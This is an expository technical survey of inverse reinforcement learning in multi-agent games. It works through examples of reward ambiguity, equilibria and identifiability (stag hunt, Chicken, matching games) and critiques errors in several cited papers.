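# Inferring agents' goals and rewards from trajectories in cooperative multi-agent tasks

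## Goals, rewards and trajectories: the problem and its terms

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. People do this in everyday life, such as when they see someone cross a room and guess which door that person is heading for. Computer scientists study it because a machine that can infer an objective from behaviour does not need a programmer to write the objective down. Biologists are interested too because animals cannot report what they want. Most of the theory concerns one agent acting alone. The problem is harder with two agents because each one's actions depend on both what it wants and what it expects the other to do. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) encountered this difficulty in recordings of animals foraging together, where an animal may approach a spot because it likes the spot or because of the other animal. The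 paper inferred different reward structures for leaders and followers.

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for that function. Ng and Russell first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour.

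### Two agents in a grid

In one example, a room is five squares wide and three deep, with target A in the middle of the left edge and target B in the middle of the right edge. A red agent and a blue agent start together on the centre square, two steps from either target. On each turn, both agents simultaneously choose to stay put or move one square. They earn 10 when both stand on the correct target, which ends the run.

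The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the two agents' positions and whether any doors are open. A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and both agents' actions in one run. The *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to each state or to each state and action, and the agent tries to accumulate reward. A *goal* is a target outcome from a listed set of candidates, here "both on A" and "both on B". Each goal is equivalent to a reward function that assigns 10 to the target outcome and 0 to everything else.

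The room is a *Markov game*, a task in which several agents act at once, their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state, and each agent has a reward function. In a general Markov game, red might want A while blue wants B or wants only to keep red away from A. A *cooperative task* is a Markov game in which the agents share one reward function.

Agents usually give later rewards less weight. A reward that comes with the first move counts in full, one with the second move is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, one with the third by γ², and so on. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward the agents can expect from there on, given their policies. Suppose A is the correct target and γ is 0.9. If both agents walk straight to A, the reward of 10 comes with the second move, so the starting state has a value of 9.

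A *Q-value* is the value of taking a particular action now and following the policies afterwards. If blue walks straight to A and waits there, red's Q-value is 9 for a step toward A, 8.1 for standing still and 7.29 for a step toward B followed by a walk back. If blue walks to B and stays there, red's Q-value is 0 for all three options. The Q-value in a Markov game therefore takes both agents' actions as input.

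### From actions to goals

To reason from actions back to goals, an observer needs an assumption about how goals produce actions. The simplest assumption is that agents always act optimally, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal. Most work therefore assumes that agents are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions more often, but not always. For a goal g, the probability of action a in state s is

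P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action.

*Bayesian inverse planning* applies this formula to a list of candidate goals. The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal, multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that goal, and rescales the results to get probabilities that sum to 1. IRL in its general form instead searches all reward functions, or all those of a certain shape, such as weighted sums of known features.

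For example, suppose Red wants either A or B, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. Red can step toward A or toward B, a step toward the target it wants is worth 1 more than a step away from it, and β is 2. If Red wants A, it steps toward A with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. If it wants B, it steps toward A with probability 0.12. After seeing one step toward A, the observer raises its probability that Red wants A from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step toward A multiplies the odds by e² again, which raises the probability to 0.98.

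An action is evidence about an agent's goal only to the extent that an agent with a different goal would have acted differently. For example, if a locked door blocks the side of B, red can only step toward A, and it does so with probability 1 whichever target it wants. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the probability that red wants A stays at 0.5 however often the observer sees the step.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, found that people reason in much this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall in the dot's way. At each pause, they rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid, the shortest route to both goals A and B went around it, and participants gave the two similar ratings. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely after the dot took the same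 route, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The model that best fitted these ratings gave the goal a 25 per cent chance of changing after each step and set β at 2. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82, and it did best with β at 0.5 because it could account for a detour only as noise. The choice of β matters a good deal. In the two-target case, the observer's probability after one step would be 0.62 with β at 0.5, instead of 0.88. The correlations measure agreement with human judgement, not accuracy about an agent's goal.

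Later work keeps the scheme but changes where the action probabilities come from. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis about a person's goal and beliefs, then adds up the logarithms of the probability ratios step by step. In the two-target case, each step would add exactly 2 to that sum.

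### Who does the inferring

The participants in Baker and colleagues' experiment were *outside observers*. They could see the dot's whole path so far, but their thoughts had no effect on it. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) also used an outside observer but put several agents in the scene, so the goal to infer could be social, such as helping or hindering another agent's attempt to get up a hill.

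Inferring the goal is harder for a *partner who watches while acting*. Suppose only red knows which target is correct. Blue has to start moving before it has all the evidence, and every turn it waits reduces the reward. Blue's own moves also affect the evidence. If blue has already started toward A, red may follow just to stay with blue, so blue can infer less from red's step than an observer who ignored blue's influence would.

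A *partner who acts in order to learn* chooses moves for the information they provide. In the locked-door example, suppose blue holds the key. A guess is right half the time, so if the correct target is worth 9 and the wrong one nothing, guessing earns 4.5 on average. Blue could instead spend one turn unlocking the door and another watching red's first free step. The two lost turns reduce the correct target's value to 7.29, but blue then picks correctly with probability 0.88, for an average of 6.4. The agent that knows the goal can also help by acting so as to teach it. This can happen in assistance games, which are cooperative tasks in which only one player knows the shared reward.

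### Why even one agent's reward is ambiguous

In the two-target case, the observer had only two candidates to choose between. Without such a list, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. The same is true of any constant reward in a task that never ends. An observer of optimal behaviour also cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by 3, because both make the same actions optimal.

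A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 5 whenever red stands on the centre square and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, red gets a bonus of 4.5 for stepping onto that square. Red loses 5 on stepping off again, but this comes one turn later and is discounted to 4.5, so it cancels the bonus. Over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever red does. The Q-values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and neither the best action nor the Boltzmann probabilities change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is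 guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour without further knowledge of the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) that potential shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria of such games, defined below, unchanged.

Noise in an agent's behaviour helps identify its reward. An agent that always picks the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent also reveals the margin, because the ratio between the frequencies of two actions depends on the difference between their Q-values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward remain undetectable when β is known and the data are unlimited. Rescaling can be detected. The only changes that cannot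 are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards again cannot be determined, because doubling every reward and halving β gives identical behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which recovers rewards and rationality together in competitive games, avoids this problem by fixing the overall size of the value function's parameters in advance.

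### What a partner adds

Red has to choose before it sees what blue does on the same turn. It can only weigh blue's possible actions b by how likely it thinks them:

Q̄(s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, a, b),

where μ is red's belief about blue. Zhang, Yang and colleagues put this averaged Q-value into the Boltzmann formula in place of the ordinary one. The record of red's actions now has two unknowns behind it, the reward and the belief, and a change in one can pass for a change in the other.

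Suppose the agents receive a reward only if they meet, 2 at one target and 1 at the other, and each chooses once where to go. An observer who initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better target sees red go to A. If β is 2 and red thought blue was equally likely to go to either target, the observer should now assign a probability of 0.73 to A being better. If red expected blue to go to A with probability 0.8, the observer's probability should be only 0.58, because red would probably have gone to A even if B had the higher reward. If red was certain that blue would go to A, it should be 0.53. An agent's actions reveal less about the reward when its partner is easier to predict, because they depend more on the partner's plans.

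Methods therefore restrict what red may believe, usually by assuming an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The meeting game has one equilibrium in which both agents go to the better target and another in which both go to the worse one, since neither would gain by switching to the better target alone. A *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) relaxes this condition by having each agent follow the Boltzmann formula, with a correct belief about the other. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) expresses the QRE as a pair of equations in which each agent's policy appears in the formula for the other's. For the meeting game with β at 2, the solution has both agents going to the better target about 98 per cent of the time. With β at 5, the equations also have a solution in which both almost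 always go to the worse one.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues mention another possible restriction, level-k reasoning, in which each agent believes that its partner reasons one fewer step than it does. For their own estimates, they instead set each animal's belief equal to the partner's recorded behaviour. This is reasonable for animals that know each other but doubtful for strangers.

Once blue's policy is fixed, red faces an ordinary one-agent problem whose transition probabilities, called the *induced dynamics*, already contain blue's choices. An observer who misjudges what red expects blue to do in effect models red with the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved for the one-agent case that even a mild error of this sort can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

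### Four measures of success

Researchers judge a method in four ways, and the results need not agree.

The most direct test is the *error in the reward*, which requires a task where the experimenters know the true reward function. Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor measure, because a rescaled reward can be far from the original but lead to the same optimal behaviour. Many papers report a correlation instead. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses Pearson correlation because it ignores scale and added constants. Pearson correlation does not ignore potential shaping, so a harmless bonus on the centre square still counts as an error. Skalse and Abate propose distances between reward functions that avoid this problem and also set limits on how badly an agent could do by following the wrong reward.

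*Match of behaviour* compares what an agent would do under the inferred reward with what the observed agent did. One version measures the share of recorded actions that agree. Arora and Doshi object that a single disagreement may occur in the one state that determines whether the task succeeds. They prefer to measure how much value the inferred policy loses under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error.

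*Accuracy in naming the goal* is the share of cases in which the most probable candidate is the right one. It depends on the number of candidates, since a coin toss scores 50 per cent on two targets. It can also overstate how much a method has inferred about an agent's preferences. An observer may correctly name A as red's goal without knowing that red dislikes crossing the wet floor on the way, and a robot that acted on that inference would take the wrong route to A.

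The most demanding test is *performance with a new partner or task*. In a simulated recommendation task, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a user's preferred topic less common among the items on offer, then compares the reward earned in this changed setting with what the best policy for the true reward would earn.

The grid shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the true reward is 10 when both agents stand on A, and the recorded blue agent always goes to A. A method infers a reward of 10 whenever the agents stand together on either target. The two reward functions differ only when both agents are on B, so the error in the reward is small. The behaviour matches perfectly, because with this partner red's best move is always toward A. But with a partner that follows red everywhere, A and B are equally good under the inferred reward, so red leads the pair to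 B half the time. The bonus on the centre square, by contrast, counts as an error in the reward but does not worsen the result with any partner.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of the warning for one agent. Where a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour may take practically any value. A new partner changes the transition probabilities red faces in the same way.

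## A stag hunt: how little one equilibrium reveals in a general Markov game

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare without knowing what the other will choose. Catching a stag takes both of them. In the version in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020), each hunter gets 3 if both choose stag and 1.5 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomises, called pure equilibria. In one, both choose stag, and in the other, both choose hare.

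Suppose an observer who does not know these payoffs watches the hunters choose stag every time. Freihaut and Ramponi asked which rewards fit such a record, in this game and in general Markov games. They define the *feasible reward set* of an observed Nash equilibrium π as all combinations of reward functions, one per agent, for which

Vⁱ(s; πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ Vⁱ(s; π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

for every agent i, every state s and every other policy π̃ⁱ that agent i could adopt. The partner's policy, π⁻ⁱ, is the same on both sides. The condition therefore compares an agent's options only against what the partner actually did.

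For the hunters, this amounts to two inequalities. Hunter 1 must get at least as much from stag as from hare when hunter 2 hunts stag, and the same must hold with the hunters swapped. Hunter 2 never hunts hare in the record, so hunter 1's two rewards for that case can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of rewards that fit. The table lists hunter 1's choice and reward first.

| Choices | True rewards | First fit | Second fit |
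|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under the first fit, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. The second fit also removes the hare equilibrium, but it adds two new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. The original game is about coordinating, whereas under the second fit a hunter does better to hunt stag when the other hunts hare.

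In a Markov game with a pure equilibrium, every feasible reward has the form

Rⁱ(s, a) = Vⁱ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vⁱ(s′) − Aⁱ(s, a),

where a is the joint action and V is any function of the state. The terms in V are potential shaping, which is already present with one agent. The term A is zero when both agents take their recorded actions and zero or more when only agent i departs from them. When the partner departs, A can be any number, positive or negative. Freihaut and Ramponi's own formula sets A to zero in that last case, but this must be a slip, since it would exclude both of their examples above.

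### New equilibria and their cost

The extra freedom matters when someone uses the inferred reward to train new agents. For a single agent, all policies that are optimal under a given reward have the same value, but equilibria of a game can differ in value, and training may lead to one that nobody observed.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with a four-state Markov game. They label it a stag hunt in their figure, but its payoffs are those of the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Each agent picks one of two actions on the first turn. Their choices determine the first reward and the second state, where they stay forever and collect the same reward on every turn.

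| Actions | True first reward | True reward per later turn | Inferred first reward | Inferred reward per later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both first | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| first, second | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| second, first | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| both second | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The observer sees both agents take the first action. This is an equilibrium under both the true reward and the inferred one, but under the inferred reward the two mismatches are also equilibria. If new agents learn a mismatch, they earn nothing in the true game, however long they play.

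Freihaut and Ramponi measure the loss by the *Nash gap*, the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. When γ is 0.9, an agent that switched from "first, second" to a match would gain 2 at once and 9 in later rewards, so the gap is 11. When γ is 0.99, the gap is 101. In general, it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Total discounted rewards cannot grow faster than that, so in this sense the result is as bad as possible. If training picks one of the three equilibria at random, the expected gap is at least 2/(3(1 − γ)).

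The example depends on ties. Under the inferred reward, an agent whose partner takes the first action gets the same reward from either of its own actions. If the observer required the recorded action to be strictly better, neither mismatch could be an equilibrium. But this requirement rules out mismatches only when each agent has two actions. With three, the agents could settle on "second, third", where neither takes its recorded action and the record doesn't constrain the rewards.

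Freihaut and Ramponi also tested the game numerically. They used an IRL method to find a reward that fitted one Nash equilibrium, computed the equilibria under that reward, chose one at random and measured its Nash gap in the original game. Over 10,000 repetitions, new equilibria appeared and the average gap was above zero.

They consider two remedies. An observer who knew every equilibrium of the true game could require the inferred reward to preserve them all, but computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. A method could instead look for a reward under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. This would stop new agents from learning a mismatch, but in the stag hunt the method would wrongly infer that hunting hare together is not an equilibrium.

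### Inferring one agent's reward at a time

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already noticed that a single equilibrium reveals little about a game. Their method treats each agent separately, holding its partners to their recorded policies and running ordinary IRL on the induced dynamics. This avoids computing equilibria during learning, which is often the computationally demanding part.

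If the one-agent algorithms reproduce the recorded agent's total reward to within ε, whatever the true reward, the recorded behaviour is guaranteed to be an ε-equilibrium under the inferred rewards, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by deviating. In single-step games, policies trained on the inferred rewards are also close to an equilibrium of the true game. The proof does not extend to longer games because agents can affect each other's future states.

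The new method still worked well in a longer game, Keep-Away, in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and another pushes it away. Regret, measured here as the most that either agent could gain by deviating under the true rewards, was 0.011 for the demonstrators, 0.067 for the new method and 41.3 for random policies. Copying the recorded actions did slightly better than the new method, at 0.032.

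The method can achieve low regret without finding the right rewards. Because the partner's policy is fixed, the inferred reward cannot depend on what the partner does. In a one-step game, the method therefore recovers one row of the payoff table, or an average of several rows. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight and crash. From a record in which driver 1 always swerved and driver 2 always went straight, the method inferred that driver 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver does. These rewards fit the record perfectly. But against a driver who always swerved, driver 1 would do better to go straight, while the inferred reward predicts that it would still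 swerve.

Fu and colleagues propose a measure of how well an inferred reward captures a game. They call a reward R *ε-player-agnostic* if, for every agent i and every possible partner policy π⁻ⁱ,

| max Rⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − max R*ⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) | < ε,

where R* is the true reward and each maximum is over agent i's own policies. The useful part is "every possible partner", since the usual tests check only the partner in the record. The rest of the definition has problems. It compares how much an agent could earn, and ignores how. If the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, a reward with the two swapped passes perfectly and recommends the wrong action every time. Adding 5 to every reward, which changes nothing about behaviour, fails. It would be better to measure how much true reward an agent loses against each partner by following the inferred one.

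An auction experiment by Fu and colleagues comes close to this. They inferred one bidder's reward from a four-person first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, then made the item less valuable to the other three and let everyone adapt. In the new auction, a bidder who knew its true reward earned 0.464 on average. It earned 0.458 with an inferred reward that had only one unknown, how much the bidder valued the item. With a neural network representing the whole reward function, it earned 0.366, less than the 0.386 it got by keeping its old bidding strategy. The results for the two kinds of inferred reward had been much closer in the original auction, at 0.252 and 0.223. Knowing the rules of the auction supplied information about the reward that was missing from the recorded bids.

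A single equilibrium can still be useful when only the environment changes. Freihaut and Ramponi inferred rewards for two agents with different goals on a 3-by-3 grid, again from one Nash equilibrium. Copying the recorded actions worked better at first in the original grid. When they added an obstacle, the copied policy never got the first agent to its goal, while agents trained on the inferred rewards did much better. Both agents kept their goals and relearned together, so the test doesn't show what happens when one of them meets a different kind of partner.

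### What noisy behaviour adds

The hunters' record contained no information about hare because neither hunter ever chose it. Agents in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) try everything occasionally. Freihaut and Ramponi obtain such behaviour by *entropy regularisation*, which gives an agent a bonus of −λ log μ(a | s) for taking action a, so that rare actions earn more. The weight λ is the reciprocal of the rationality parameter β. If the partner's policy is ν, the agent's best policy is the Boltzmann formula with the partner-averaged Q-value:

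μ(a | s) = exp(Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b) / λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take logarithms, multiply by λ and write V(s) for λ log Z(s), which is the value of the state including future bonuses. This gives

λ log μ(a | s) = Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b) − V(s).

The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting that and rearranging gives the main equation:

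Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ ν(b | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

The left side is the *partner-averaged reward*, the reward the agent can expect from action a before it knows what its partner will do. An observer who knows λ can estimate everything on the right side except V from data, and any choice of V gives a reward that fits.

In the stag hunt with λ at 0.25, there is a QRE in which each hunter chooses stag about 97.8 per cent of the time. Let x be how much more hunter 1 gets from stag than from hare when hunter 2 hunts stag, and let y be the same difference when hunter 2 hunts hare. The observer learns that

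0.978x + 0.022y = 0.94.

The true values are x = 1 and y = −1.5, but x = 0.74 and y = 10 fit just as well. With the second pair, stag is always better, so the hare equilibrium disappears.

Noise does rule out some mistakes in practice. For hare to be the better reply to stag, x would have to be negative, and then y would have to be more than 40. An algorithm that searches for rewards of ordinary size will not return such values. This may explain why, when Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their numerical test with a QRE as the observation, no new pure equilibria appeared and the inferred rewards correlated much better with the true ones.

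The shortage of equations gets worse in larger games. With |S| states, |A| actions for the agent and |B| for its partner, the reward has |S||A||B| unknown entries, but the agent's behaviour gives only |S||A| equations. In the two-target room from the previous section, the agents can occupy 225 combinations of squares and have five actions each. Red's reward has 5,625 unknown entries and V adds 225 more unknowns, but red's behaviour gives only 1,125 equations. Blue's behaviour gives another 1,125, but in a general Markov game these constrain blue's reward. They help determine red's reward only if the two agents share the same reward, as they do in the next section.

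### Two partners

Freihaut and Ramponi next ask when an observer can recover at least the partner-averaged reward. Earlier single-agent work showed that observing an agent pursue the same reward in two different environments can be enough. Here a new partner can replace a new environment, because it changes the dynamics the agent faces.

Call the agent's policies with the two partners μ₁ and μ₂, the induced transition probabilities P₁ and P₂, and the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. If the averaged reward is the same in both cases, the two versions of the main equation must agree:

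V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) = λ log μ₂(a | s) − λ log μ₁(a | s).

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values in V₁ and V₂. The observer can never determine all of them, because adding suitable constants to V₁ and V₂ leaves every equation true. Doing so only adds a constant to the reward. The averaged reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations determine everything else, that is, when their coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

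In the two-target room, the matrix would need rank 449. If blue cannot affect where red ends up and the discount factor stays the same, the rank cannot exceed 435, however differently the two partners move. The observer could then add any function of red's own square to both V₁ and V₂, and every equation would still hold. Since there are 15 squares, this leaves 15 quantities undetermined instead of one. To reach rank 449, the second partner has to change what happens to red in enough different ways.

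The condition requires the averaged reward to stay the same when the partner changes. This is a strong assumption because the average is over the partner's actions, so a new partner usually changes it. Suppose an agent gets 1 for choosing the same action as its partner and 0 otherwise. The averaged rewards for the agent's first and second actions are 0.8 and 0.2 if the partner takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, but 0.3 and 0.7 if the partner takes it 30 per cent of the time.

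The assumption holds if the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and the agent's own action. If partners have two actions, these are the only cases where it holds, at least in states where the partners behave differently. If they have more, it could also hold by coincidence. The two-target task satisfies the assumption if the agents get their 10 for being in the state where both stand on the target. If they get the 10 for the move that takes them there, the reward depends on both agents' moves and the assumption fails. So whether the task satisfies the assumption depends on how the observer writes down the reward.

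To recover more than an average, Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that split into one term per player:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b).

If the observer sees two environments with different transitions but the same partner policy, the average of R_B is the same in both and cancels. The required rank is again 2|S| − 1. The two environments still reveal only the averaged reward, because the cancelled term contained all the information about how much the agent cares which action its partner takes.

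For two different partners, they fix R_B at zero for one of the partner's actions and state that rank |S|(|B| + 1) − 1 is enough to recover both terms. The paper's main text gives 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1, which is more than the number of columns in the matrix. Even the smaller rank cannot be achieved. In a one-step game, R_B adds the same amount to all of the agent's options, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices and cannot be recovered from them. In longer games, one can always add a bonus that depends on the state and the partner's action and, for each partner, has the same average in every state. The agent cannot influence how much of this bonus it collects, so it behaves exactly as before. Recovering the full reward requires further restrictions or more varied data, such as the records of several groups in the three-chefs case below.

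### How much data it takes

All this assumes unlimited data. For a finite sample, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the observer has a simulator and can ask it for the next state after any joint action in any state. They bound the number of samples needed, leaving out logarithmic factors, by

γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ_min⁴).

The product |S||A||B| appears because the observer must sample every joint action in every state. It grows exponentially with the number of agents. R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε is the acceptable error, measured by how much an agent could gain by deviating in the regularised game. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples.

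The factor (1 − γ)⁴ reflects how errors build up over time. Errors in the transition probabilities matter more when later states have larger values, which contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Errors in the reward accumulate over the run, which contributes another. The number of samples grows with the square of the product of these two factors, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 10,000.

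Δ_min is the smallest probability that either agent gives to any action in any state. It appears in the bound because working out the reward for one partner action means dividing by how often the partner takes it. It contributes a factor of 10,000 if the rarest action has probability 0.1, and 100 million if that probability is 0.01. This is a worst-case bound, and a typical game may need far fewer samples.

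The γ² in the numerator looks wrong. It implies that a one-step game, where γ is 0, needs no data, but the observer would still have to estimate both policies. The factor should apply only to the part of the error that comes from the transition probabilities.

A large λ, not a small one as Freihaut and Ramponi remark, can keep Δ_min large, because more noise makes rare actions more common. But raising λ also magnifies any error in estimating the agent's policy, because the main equation multiplies log μ by λ.

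### Is the noisy equilibrium unique?

Another reason Freihaut and Ramponi give for using a QRE is that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. If so, agents trained on the right reward could not end up in a different equilibrium from the one observed.

The meeting game in the previous section, which had more than one QRE with β at 5, already shows that this is not true in general. A simpler game shows where the extra equilibria come from. Two players each choose one of two actions, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the partner takes the first action with probability q, the averaged rewards are q and 1 − q, so a player takes the first action with probability

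p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2q − 1) / λ)).

The same equation holds with p and q swapped. When λ is 1, the only solution is for both players to choose at random. When λ is 0.25, there are three solutions, in which both players take the first action with probability 0.98, 0.5 or 0.02. The extra solutions appear when λ falls below 0.5, because a player then responds so strongly to a small bias in its partner's behaviour that the bias can sustain itself.

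The first turn of Freihaut and Ramponi's example has the same problem. Taken as a one-step game with λ at 1, it has three QREs, in which the two agents' probabilities of taking the first action are (0.88, 0.80), (0.56, 0.44) and (0.20, 0.12). Including the later rewards makes matching more valuable, so a unique equilibrium requires even more noise. Their experiment found a QRE by repeatedly updating each agent's policy in response to the other's until neither changed. When there are several equilibria, the result can depend on where this procedure starts.

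They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) for uniqueness. That paper proves that there is exactly one QRE for any positive amount of noise, but only in networks of competitive games where the players' rewards, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. A year earlier, Leonardos and Piliouras had found that in coordination games like the stag hunt, equilibria can merge or disappear as the noise changes. There are several at low noise, but only one that attracts learning agents remains at high noise.

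The original theory of QRE does not guarantee a unique equilibrium either. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that a QRE always exists. They also showed that in almost all games, following one particular path of QREs as the noise falls to zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium, but other QREs can exist alongside that path. Noise can even add equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) describes several QREs in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

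The main equation for the averaged reward still holds, because it holds at every QRE, but the reward is not enough to predict behaviour. Suppose an observer of the matching game with λ at 0.25 sees each player take the first action 98 per cent of the time and infers the reward exactly. A new agent trained on that reward with a copy of itself might learn to take the second action 98 per cent of the time. If it were then paired with one of the original players, the two would match only about 4 per cent of the time.

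Even a unique equilibrium would not make the reward identifiable. With λ = 1, players in the matching game choose at random. They would do the same if they got 1 for choosing different actions, or if they always got nothing. All three games have the same unique QRE.

Games in which one player's gain is the other's loss are easier in both respects. Their QRE is unique, and a single reward function describes both players, so the behaviour of both is evidence about it. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proves that only one reward function fits the QRE of such a game if a rank condition holds and the Q-values are weighted sums of known features. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* uses the same kind of restriction when λ is unknown, combining the equations from all states to find the weights. Players in a cooperative task also share a single reward function, but the task can have several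 equilibria, as the matching game shows.

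## A matching game: what changes when both players share one reward

Cooperation makes rewards easier to infer, mostly because the players choose their actions jointly and only slightly because they share a reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists fully cooperative tasks among the successes of multi-agent IRL and describes their reward structures as tightly constrained. Yet even when players share a reward, an observer may be unable to tell a team that wants to match from one that wants to avoid matching.

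In the matching game from the previous section, both players get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With λ at 1, players who choose independently pick at random, and they would do the same if the reward were for mismatching or were constant. Each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 under all three reward functions, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more data.

Now suppose that a single controller chooses for both players and applies the formula to the joint action:

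π(a, b) = exp(R(a, b) / λ) / Σ exp(R(a′, b′) / λ).

Each of the two matches now has probability e/(2e + 2), about 0.366, and each mismatch has probability 1/(2e + 2), about 0.134. Multiplying λ by the logarithm of the ratio of the match probability to the mismatch probability gives exactly 1, the difference in payoff. In the mismatching game the same calculation gives −1, and with a constant reward it gives 0.

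Under the controller, each player still takes each action half the time, so an observer who tallied red's and blue's actions separately would learn nothing from the change. The evidence is the correlation between their actions, which match 73 per cent of the time instead of 50.

The players can fill the controller's role themselves. If red moves first and blue sees the move before replying, blue matches it with probability 0.73. Red expects the same reward from either action and picks at random, so the four probabilities are the same as before.

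As with one agent, the observer needs some noise to measure the difference. When λ is 0.1, each mismatch occurs only about once in 44,000 rounds.

### Counting the equations

In a one-step game, or a single state, a shared reward has |A||B| unknown entries. If the players choose independently, comparing each of red's actions with its first action gives

Σ ν(b) [R(a, b) − R(1, b)] = λ log(μ(a) / μ(1)),

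where μ and ν are the policies of red and blue. There are |A| − 1 such equations, and blue's behaviour gives |B| − 1 more. A controller's behaviour gives one equation for every joint action except the one that serves as the baseline, which makes |A||B| − 1.

| How the players choose | Equations about one reward function | Unknowns left, 2 actions each | Unknowns left, 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
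| Independently, separate rewards | \|A\| − 1 for red's reward | 3 of 4 | 21 of 25 |
| Independently, shared reward | \|A\| + \|B\| − 2 | 2 of 4 | 17 of 25 |
| Jointly, shared reward | \|A\|\|B\| − 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 25 |

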